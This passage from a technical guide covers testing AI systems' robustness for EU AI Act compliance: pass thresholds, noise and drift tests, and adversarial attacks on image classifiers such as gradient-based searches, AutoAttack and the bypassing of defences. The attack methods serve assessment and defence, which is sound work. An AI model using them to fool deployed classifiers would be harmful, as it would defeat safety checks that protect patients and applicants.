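Whether a test is judged by the point estimate or the lower bound affects who bears the risk of an unlucky result. A classifier with a true rate of 84%, just below the 85% threshold, has nearly a one-in-three chance of passing a 400-image test judged by the point estimate, but only about a 2% chance if the test is judged by the lower bound. However, using the lower bound also fails many systems that are only slightly better than required. A classifier with a true rate of 87% would fail almost two times in three, because it needs at least 351 correct results out of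 400. The supplier can reduce this risk by paying for a larger test. With 696 correct out of 800, which is also 87%, the lower bound is just above 85%.

A standard therefore has to specify which figure to compare with the threshold, or two suppliers could report the same result and one would pass while the other failed. Under Paul and Nandy's rule, the software compares the point estimate, although their framework also uses a 95% confidence level to decide how many of the chatbot's answers people should review. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics. They also want laboratories to report how much results vary between runs and between computers, because some AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. They consider a test reproducible if the measured property stays within a defined range, even when individual outputs differ.

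The standard also has to limit repeated attempts. Under the point-estimate rule, a supplier whose classifier has a true rate of 84% would have about a two in three chance of passing if it tested the classifier on three separate sets of 400 images and submitted only the best result. Results for small groups of patients are also less certain. If 50 of the 400 images came from patients over 80 and the system caught 44 of them, the rate would be 88%, but the lower bound would be only about 80%. A hospital that wants assurance about older patients has to ask for more images of them before testing starts.

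These calculations help only if the sample is representative. Four hundred images contain less information than the formula assumes if they all come from one quiet month or include several from each patient.

### Catalogues of requirements and tests

Few hospitals or lenders have the expertise to write testable requirements from scratch. Several groups have compiled catalogues that could help, but most of these are more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding what result is good enough.

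Owotogbe and colleagues asked what any robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and drew from them 43 "meta-requirements", which describe what an audit method should support without prescribing a particular test. One is that an audit should define its scope and justify anything it leaves out. In July and August 2026 they asked practitioners to rate each one. The 128 valid responses produced 5,504 ratings, of which 81% expressed agreement. Every item had at least 72% agreement, and none was dropped. Two respondents pointed out that the list left out models, data and services supplied by other companies, so the researchers added a 44th item.

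That level of agreement is less impressive than it looks, because few people would disagree that an audit should check the quality of its data. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to answer favourably on this subject. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The researchers recruited them through GitHub and LinkedIn, and only about 8% of the people invited replied. The comments, which led to the missing item and many changes of wording, are probably more valuable than the scores. Nobody has yet tested whether the list improves a real audit.

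*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's duties under eleven headings: the seven requirements of the 2019 European guidelines, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. It links each duty to methods of checking it, which are either controls, such as a documented procedure, or tests of how the system behaves. It also labels each method by what the method examines: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

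The list of methods for robustness and safety has seven entries. Five are tests: stress testing, drift detection (watching for changes in incoming data), chaos engineering (causing faults on purpose), red teaming (having people attack the system) and checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The other two are controls: backup components and a way to hand over to a person. None of the seven has a threshold. As worded, several of the tests require only that somebody has done the work. For example, an assessor following the red teaming entry checks whether adversarial testing takes place, so a supplier could meet the requirement even if its system failed the test.

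*AI Assessment in Practice* presents a more technically detailed certification scheme, which Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. The team analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and turned them into objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". Reliability, which includes robustness, has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance. The team also identified 95 technical methods for assessing AI models and chose 50 for practical testing, partly based on their running time and computing requirements. It tried the workflow on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites.

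Even here, the applicant sets its own targets. One objective requires it to define performance metrics, and it complies by choosing a suitable set, stating the expected performance and justifying the choice. A certifier can then see the reasoning, but two certified products may have met very different targets. Forster and colleagues also report that human oversight lacks established technical methods and that fairness has no universally accepted metrics.

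In an earlier project, *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's principles into technical requirements for large language models and tested 12 models, all long since superseded, on up to 23 benchmarks. Each benchmark gave a score between 0 and 1, and the team took simple averages. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84.

The project is still useful because it shows what goes wrong when legal duties become scores. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the available test could not detect memorised data. The researchers could find no adequate way to measure explainability, or corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results. Averaging also hid weak spots. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 overall despite scoring only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety, because it scored almost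 1 for privacy and for social and environmental well-being. Guldimann and colleagues chose a simple average because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But a provider has to meet every requirement that applies to it, so a good privacy score can't make up for poor robustness. A separate pass mark for each requirement would reflect this better.

The framework's makers stated that it was not an official audit tool. But one of them, the company LatticeFlow AI, later announced that it had used COMPL-AI to find "critical compliance gaps" in cybersecurity and bias in smaller models released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Act sets no numerical score for either, so the company was judging the gaps by its own reading of the law. Other researchers have since examined whether language models could assess compliance with the Act. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) measures how well they reproduce human experts'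 judgments.

### General standards and sector thresholds

The catalogues may have good reason to omit thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for AI in general cannot set performance limits that suit every sector, because the tolerable error depends on the harm it causes and on what the public and regulators expect. A miss rate acceptable in software that removes offensive posts could be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool.

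The difficulty persists within a single sector. Suppose the X-ray classifier exactly meets its acceptance criterion, flagging 85% of urgent images and 10% of routine ones. In an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 images are urgent, it flags 170 urgent images and 80 routine ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts are correct. In a screening clinic where only 10 in 1,000 are urgent, it flags eight or nine urgent images and 99 routine ones, so radiologists there would soon learn to ignore it.

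Bisconti and Galisai propose a general standard that would define families of tests, the evidence a provider must keep and shared terms, with profiles for particular uses that would add numerical limits. A clinical profile for triage, for example, could set minimum rates for correctly identifying urgent cases and routine ones, each for a stated range in the proportion of cases that are urgent. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with entirely different limits, so laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

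Tamponi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and note that the Commission's standardisation request already allows for it. Under the request, standards may include specifications for particular sectors and should offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing between them. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, wants a small number of general requirements that are precise enough to apply, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. They would also add a public collection of recommended tests, because a printed standard quickly goes out of date. Standards bodies would maintain the collection, and providers could propose methods for it. Providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so the collection would need independent reviewers.

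The layered approach has drawbacks. The general robustness standard is already late, and every profile would need its own experts, drafts and votes. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that an AI regulator and a medical regulator may each assume that the other is checking a safeguard. Until a profile exists, the provider chooses the number, and a general standard can only require it to explain the choice. Owotogbe and colleagues favour this arrangement, advising standards bodies to require minimum evidence, disclosure of the auditor's access and reasons for each choice rather than mandate a single test or threshold.

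A general standard could still set rules for how to calculate a lower bound, how many attempts a supplier may make and whether it must report the failed ones, since these questions are the same for a lender as for a hospital. Such rules would make results comparable even where the thresholds differ.

### What a passed test leaves open

A pass supports only the claim as written. If the X-ray system meets its criterion on scanner model B, the hospital has learned little about how it would perform on scanner model C, on children or under attack. A pass for the classifier alone would not cover the rest of the system. A pass also cannot show that 85% was the right threshold. Paul and Nandy regard misplaced confidence as the main risk of their framework, since a pass shows only that the system met the checks and thresholds someone chose.

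A passing test result also goes out of date. The chatbot in Paul and Nandy's trial answered questions using passages from a collection of 84,000 documents, which its operators rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three of these rebuilds raised the share of answers containing invented information from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model's parameters had not changed, so a rule requiring retests only after retraining would have missed this increase.

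Retesting everything after each small change would be expensive, and one practitioner in Owotogbe and colleagues' survey warned against it. It is more practical to list in the claim the changes that would invalidate it. For the X-ray system, these would include retraining the model, installing new resizing software and switching to a scanner other than model B.

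## Robustness to noise, faults and changing conditions

A new scanner, a software update or a recession can make a test result out of date. Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers such unintended problems, and Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks. Before release, engineers can test for unintended problems by corrupting test inputs in controlled steps or by collecting real inputs from the new conditions. After release, they have to monitor for changes they did not test.

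### Damaging the inputs in steps

The tester first measures performance on clean data, then alters the same data at several strengths and measures performance at each one. The tester reports the drop from the clean result, both overall and for the group with the largest drop. The table shows invented results for the X-ray classifier under simulated noise. The test set contains 400 urgent images, 100 of them from patients over 80.

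| Noise | Urgent images caught, all patients | Urgent images caught, patients over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 87% |
| Mild | 87% | 84% |
| Moderate | 84% | 74% |
| Severe | 70% | 50% |

At the moderate level, the overall rate falls by only four percentage points, but the rate for patients over 80 falls by 13. The tester also has to run the routine images, because noise can increase false alarms. A draft standard from ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, also requires tests of meaningful combinations, since a patient may move during a scan that is already noisy.

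Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this procedure into a shared benchmark called ImageNet-C. They took ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied 15 types of corruption, including blur, fog and image compression, at five severities each. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier:

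corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On clean photographs it made 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage on corrupted ones.

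A model can score well on mean corruption error simply because it is accurate on clean images. To measure only the decline in accuracy caused by corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error rate before dividing. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 20% on clean images to an average of 50% in fog, while AlexNet's rises from 40% to 65%. The model's corruption error is 50/65, or 77%, but its relative corruption error is 30/25, or 120%. It still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog, but its error rate has risen more. By the relative measure, image classifiers had barely improved between AlexNet and ResNet.

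Researchers still use ImageNet-C. *SwordBench* (2026) includes it but leaves out the highest severity, because corruption at that level often hides the object completely. For medical images, *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces MediMeta-C, which has seven types of corruption at five severities.

The severity scale in a noise test needs as much scrutiny as the score. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues, 2025) simulates the grain that appears when too few X-ray photons reach the detector. At severity *s*, each pixel receives 1,000/*s*² photons, so severity 1 means 1,000 photons and severity 10 means ten. Doubling the severity halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

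Jiu and colleagues' classifiers coped fairly well overall, but not on every task. In telling a collapsed lung from a partly deflated one, the AUROC fell by 0.355, most of the distance between a perfect score (1) and guessing (0.5). However, ordinary X-ray systems use 1,000 to 10,000 photons per pixel, and Jiu and colleagues describe the highest severities as stress tests. They also based the severity scale on rule-of-thumb constants rather than scanner measurements. A hospital should therefore set its pass mark at noise levels its own equipment can produce.

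### Moving to a new hospital

Moving a classifier to a new hospital changes many conditions at once, rather than one at a time as simulated noise does. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested two classifiers trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The 25,554 test images came from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

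The models mostly kept their ability to rank patients when tested on images from new sites. For one model, DenseNet-121, the average AUROC over eight findings fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Over the ten findings that could be compared between the NIH and Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images by consensus, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

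The cut-offs performed much worse. With cut-offs chosen on NIH data, DenseNet-121 caught 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (one of 121 cases). For enlarged hearts, the share it caught fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. Yet the AUROC for both findings at Stanford was above 0.82.

These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose sick patients score about 0.6, healthy ones about 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.5. If every score halves at a new hospital, the sick still rank above the healthy, but nobody reaches the cut-off. A supplier that reports only AUROC could present this as a successful transfer.

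Chapagai and colleagues can't attribute the failure to the scanner alone, because the hospitals also differed in their patients, their labels and how they positioned people for the X-ray. To measure the effect of a new machine, a hospital needs a more controlled comparison. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation, and suggests running the same slides through the old and new systems. A tissue slide is easy to scan twice, but a second chest X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so a radiology department would usually have to compare different patients.

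When a model performs worse on new data, the supplier's response should depend on whether the model ranks cases poorly or only needs a new threshold. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a system whose mean AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970 when it moved to 13 hospitals across Thailand. At the original threshold, however, it detected just 67% of cases of atelectasis, or partly deflated lung. A new threshold could recover many of those missed cases but would add some false alarms. The tuberculosis model in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.999 on validation data from its own source and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. That model would need retraining, because changing the threshold can't correct such poor ranking.

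In a live trial reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI initially would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the AI's threshold, and its recall rate fell to 6.7%. They could do this quickly because recall rates can be measured without diagnoses, but those rates don't show whether the women the AI no longer flags have cancer.

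### Watching for drift

Conditions can also change gradually after a successful launch, which engineers call drift. Measuring accuracy in use is slow or expensive because someone has to supply the right answers, so many monitoring systems track only the model's inputs or outputs.

A typical monitor keeps a reference sample, such as 200 images from the validation data, and compares it with 200 recent ones. It reduces each image to a short list of numbers and calculates how far apart the two groups are. It then pools the 400 images and splits them at random into two groups 999 times, measuring the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, the monitor raises an alarm. At that threshold, a hospital that ran the test every week would expect two or three false alarms a year if nothing changed.

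Input monitors can detect changes that don't show up in accuracy figures. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A monitor that combined image features with model outputs detected the first wave, though with a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

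The monitor needed a lot of data, however. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the proportion of men, it detected a 40% increase with samples of 4,000 images but never raised an alarm with samples of 500. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. Small clinics would need longer, and a change that affects only a few patients could go undetected for months.

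An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean patients are at risk. *The impact of updated imaging software* compares three breast-cancer models before and after an update to the ultrasound software that produced their images. Two did better on images from the new version and one did worse.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated these questions experimentally. They changed how two chest X-ray models represented images internally, in directions that had no effect on any output. A monitor of the internal representation raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, for example with blur or lower contrast, the internal monitor detected 97% of the changes and the output monitor detected 52%.

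Both models had AUROCs below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance (0.733 and 0.714). But two other models with AUROCs above 0.75 showed the same pattern, so poor model performance is unlikely to explain it. A hospital could use the more sensitive monitor to decide when to investigate, and labelled cases to decide whether to switch the system off.

Neither kind of monitor can detect a change that affects only the correct answers. In a recession, a lender may receive the same kinds of applications as before while more borrowers default. The inputs and scores look normal, so the lender finds out only when borrowers stop repaying. The X-ray classifier is easier to check because a radiologist eventually reads every image. If a hospital let AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist, it would lose that check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial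 intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of those X-rays.

### Feedback loops

The feedback loops that Article 15(4) covers are hard to notice because the system helps to choose the evidence that could correct it.

Suppose a credit-scoring model has data on 50 loans to people in one occupation, ten of whom defaulted. The model estimates a default rate of 20%, but the true rate is 10%. If the lender rejects anyone above 15%, it stops lending to this group and gets no new repayment data to correct the estimate. If the model had estimated 5%, the lender would have approved these applicants and soon learned the true rate. New repayment data therefore corrects underestimates of default risk, but not overestimates high enough to stop the lending.

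An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the test data also come from approved applicants. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay. This costs money, but it provides evidence about the people the model has excluded.

The X-ray classifier could create a subtler feedback loop. If radiologists examine the images it marks urgent more closely, they will find more disease in them, and their reports will become the labels for the next round of training. The model would then learn partly from its own influence on the radiologists. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers study biased outputs from feedback loops mostly as a fairness problem, so an engineer who searches only for work on robustness may miss this research.

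### Redundancy and fallback

Article 15(4) also mentions backup plans and redundancy, meaning spare components that take over after a failure. Redundancy works best against independent faults. If a server is down 1% of the time, two servers that fail independently are both down 0.01% of the time. Two copies of the same classifier don't protect against a new scanner, because they will misread the same images. A second model with different training data might help, but only a test can show whether its errors overlap with the first model's.

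Testers check these arrangements by causing faults on purpose. For the X-ray system, they could disconnect the scanner, fill the server's disk or send a file with half the image missing. The fallback is for radiologists to read images in order of arrival, as they did before the hospital bought the software. The acceptance criteria could be that no image disappears and staff see a warning within five minutes. Staff need the warning because an empty list of urgent cases looks the same on a quiet morning as after a crash.

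A system can fail while its software keeps running. If the system is meant to hand over to a person in unfamiliar conditions, ISO notes that the assessment can focus on whether the system detects those conditions accurately. A hospital should also rehearse the handover at a busy time, because a fallback that needs three radiologists won't work on a night shift with only one.

### Rewording tests for language models

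To test a language model's robustness, testers change the wording or layout of its input text while keeping the meaning. They can introduce typing errors, replace words with synonyms or rewrite whole sentences. They can also turn a paragraph into a list or change the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The ISO draft gives examples from CheckList, a method from 2020, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a social media post, neither of which should change the model's answer.

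These tests take little effort because nobody has to know the right answer. The tester only counts how often the answer changes, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did when they measured how often a classifier's prediction changed between nearly identical video frames. Stable answers can still be wrong, so testers also need some questions with known answers. A person also has to check that the rewordings keep the original meaning. For example, "has never missed a payment" and "has not missed a payment this year" look similar but mean different things to a lender.

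Suppose a lender uses a language model to extract applicants' incomes from their letters. A tester rewrites each of 200 letters in five ways, and the extracted income changes in 60 of the 1,000 cases, or 6%. Language models can give different answers to identical input, so the tester also submits each original letter five more times and finds changes in 2% of cases. The rewording therefore accounts for about four percentage points.

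It also matters how many letters the changes come from. If the 60 changes come from 12 letters, the model has trouble with a few unusual documents. If they come from 60 different letters, almost a third of applicants could get a different result by rephrasing a sentence.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers an assessor

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2023, European edition) gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a property holds. They can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3, the draft on statistical methods, is the most relevant to the tests described here. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as under development, with voting on the draft closed.

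An assessor could use Part 3 as a checklist for the supplier's procedure. The supplier has to describe the domain of use, meaning the range of inputs the system should handle, and list the disturbances that may occur there. It must set and justify its thresholds before the test. Once the system is running, the supplier must regularly collect new data and apply the same thresholds to them. The draft also covers moving the system to different hardware, where less precise arithmetic can change a model's outputs.

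Part 3 gives no threshold values, however, and its basic rule counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than the chosen amount. Because that limit is purely relative, an assessor should add an absolute minimum, as Paul and Nandy's rule does. Another passage suggests that consistently confident predictions indicate robustness, but Chapagai and colleagues note that after a system is moved to a new hospital, many wrong outputs look as confident as correct ones.

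The series also leaves out other kinds of model, and Tamponi and colleagues criticise this narrow scope. The series would not cover a credit scorer built from decision trees, which sort applicants through yes-or-no questions, although the scorer's supplier could use most of the procedure.

### Disturbances that nobody listed

A model can do well on 15 types of image corruption and fail on the sixteenth, and an average score makes that failure easier to overlook. ResNet-50's mean corruption error of 76.7%, for example, includes errors of 57% for brightness changes and 89% for frosted-glass blur. The mean also gives every type equal weight, although a hospital will have many images blurred by movement and none obscured by fog.

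A good score on ImageNet-C may also mean that a model has seen the disturbances before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed that the huge image collections used to train recent models already contain noise, blur and compression. They created six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and found that models with similar scores on older benchmarks scored very differently on the new ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) warns that deliberately training on listed corruptions can also make a model overfit to them.

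Testers can respond by holding some disturbances back for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich provided four extra types for this purpose, and *BIRD* (2025) describes training for robustness to 15 types and testing on the other four. This test is fairly easy, because one of the four is a blur and the training types include several blurs. The mosaics are a harder test, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on them. Robustness can therefore extend to unfamiliar disturbances, at least for everyday photographs. An auditor could do the same for the X-ray classifier by telling the supplier which kinds of disturbance to expect but keeping a few specific ones secret.

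The objection is weaker against a claim limited to stated conditions, such as the one about adult patients and scanner model B. The quality of such a claim depends on its list of disturbances, so the ISO draft recommends deriving disturbances from the intended use, then adding those revealed by real failures. The list will still be incomplete when the system goes live, and the hospital has to rely on its monitor, its radiologists' re-readings and a rehearsed fallback for the disturbances it omits.

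## Robustness to deliberately altered inputs

Deliberate alterations, which Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers, need different tests from ordinary noise because an attacker searches for a classifier's weak points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing with attacks even where no attacker is likely, to find the worst case, which random tests can easily miss. If a system fails on one random disturbance in a billion, a tester who tries a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

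NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition), sorts attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has three main groups for models that classify or predict: evasion, which uses adversarial examples; poisoning; and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data.

### What counts as an adversarial example

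Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an input *x* to class *c*. An altered input *z* is an adversarial example if:

- the classifier assigns *z* to some class other than *c*
- the distance between *x* and *z* is at most a limit, ε
- *z* is a valid input, for example an image whose pixels all lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

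The distance is usually a norm, which turns all the changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The hospital employee who may change each pixel's brightness by at most 2% has an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02. Changing all million pixels of an X-ray by the full 2% gives an ℓ2 distance of √(1,000,000 × 0.02²), or 20. An ℓ2 limit of 1 would instead let the employee turn one black pixel white, or change every pixel by 0.1%. Readers therefore learn very little from a test report that gives the limit without the norm.

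These limits rest on the assumption that a small change can't alter the right answer. That is reasonable for faint changes to an X-ray, but it suits credit applications poorly, because an applicant can inflate their income by half and leave every other field alone. Carlini and colleagues give the similar example of malware, which an attacker can rewrite freely as long as it still does its damage. A tester of the credit scorer would do better to list which fields an applicant can falsify, and by how much before the lender's checks would catch it.

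### Why small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attacker can make every pixel push the total in the same direction:

change in score = number of pixels × average size of a weight × shift per pixel

If an image has 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01, shifting every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction moves the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3. An urgent X-ray that scored 0.7 would fall to 0.4, below a cut-off of 0.5.

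If the same pixel shifts were randomly up or down, most of them would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.01. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is a factor of about 32 for 1,000 pixels and 1,000 for a million. A good result in a noise test is therefore poor evidence that a model resists attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly around each input and are vulnerable for the same reason as linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this. The networks it examines consist of many linear pieces, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed more of these pieces than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic that is exact for linear models is therefore probably only part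 of the explanation for deep networks.

### Searching for the worst change

To attack a deep network, a tester has to know which way to shift each pixel, and can find this from the gradient. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel, showing how quickly the model's loss (a measure of its error on that image) would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss.

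Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a more thorough search called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from a random image within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that image.
3. Shift every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved beyond the limit, put it back to the nearest allowed value.
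5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then try again from other starting points.

A gradient-based search can miss the worst altered image. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 starting points on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would not do much better. They accepted that a few isolated, much worse images could still exist.

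Computing the gradient requires white-box access. An auditor who can only submit images has to estimate it from many queries, or attack a similar model and try the altered images on the real one, which they often fool too. Carlini and colleagues note that a model that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand black-box ones, but not the reverse. A hospital that wants strong evidence should therefore require the supplier to give the tester white-box access, even if its own threat model assumes the attacker is an employee who can't see the parameters.

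### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training uses the same search to make a model more robust. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two opposing parts:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over allowed δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a training image, *y* for its label, δ for the alteration and *L* for the loss. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer part is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even with that alteration.

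The training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one against the current model, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered images, using the original labels. It then repeats the process on the next batch with the adjusted model. If PGD takes three steps per image, each round needs about four gradient computations instead of one, so training requires roughly four times as much computing.

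A low inner maximum for an image would mean that no allowed alteration could fool the model on it. Adversarial training does not prove this, because PGD finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest.

In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on adversarial images reduced a network's errors under attack far more than training on random noise did. The network, which classified handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of images altered with the one-step method. Training on randomly altered images left the error rate between 86% and 91%, while training on adversarial ones lowered it to 17.9%. However, the test used the same attack as the training, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can learn to defeat one attack without becoming robust to others. Mądry and colleagues trained models with PGD and tested them against a range of attacks. Against the strongest, the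 models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

The protection also depends on the norm used to measure the changes. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness to changes measured in other norms. For example, an X-ray classifier trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone paints over a small patch.

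### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly both before an attack and after every attack the tester has tried. Suppose the X-ray classifier gets 930 of 1,000 images right. One attack makes it misclassify 200 of those 930 images and another 150, with 100 images counted in both groups. An attacker needs only one success per image, so the attacks succeed on 250 images in total and the robust accuracy is 68%. Reporting the attacks separately would give 73% and 78%, both too high. The 68% is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it.

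Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that its results would not depend on the tester's skill. It combines two improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack, and one that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the papers reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

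One cause of PGD's failure was simple rounding. When a model is extremely confident, the usual loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided one such model's internal scores by a constant, which changed none of its decisions but allowed the attack to work.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank models. The table gives the leaderboard's best scores for CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). The ImageNet score comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). It is the score of the strongest of four leading models on a sample of 1,000 photographs.

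| Images | Limit per pixel (ℓ∞) | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (3.1%) | No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (3.1%) | Best on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (3.1%) | Best on the leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (1.6%) | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04% on the same CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so scores have improved greatly. But the top entry, from 2024, still fails on more than a quarter of the images under changes that a person would barely notice. These scores are not a guide to how an X-ray classifier would do, since CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

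High robust accuracy does not mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used four robust models to generate 1,008 images on which pairs of the models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Seventeen other robust models, which played no part in making the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The original four each matched people's choices about half the time, but this is weaker evidence because each choice agrees with exactly one model in the pair, so their average has to be 50%.

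### Why so many defences failed

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers repeatedly published defences that other researchers soon defeated. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". These defences disrupted the gradients that attackers follow to find adversarial examples, but did not remove the examples themselves.

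Suppose a supplier adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. The supplier reports near-perfect robustness. But a slightly larger change, still within the limit, pushes many pixels to the next level. A tester who knows about the rounding can apply it when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient, which makes the attack work again. If a defence alters the image at random, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws. Using such methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on the effect, and its accuracy under attack stayed at 47%.

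An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is an adaptive attack. After 2018, nearly all developers of defences said that they had tried one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used existing techniques to get past all 13 defences they tested. The defences came from leading conferences, and most had been published with an adaptive evaluation. In their own evaluations, many developers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence, or had chosen a loss that could rise without the model making a mistake. Ten published detectors of altered inputs had also been bypassed, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

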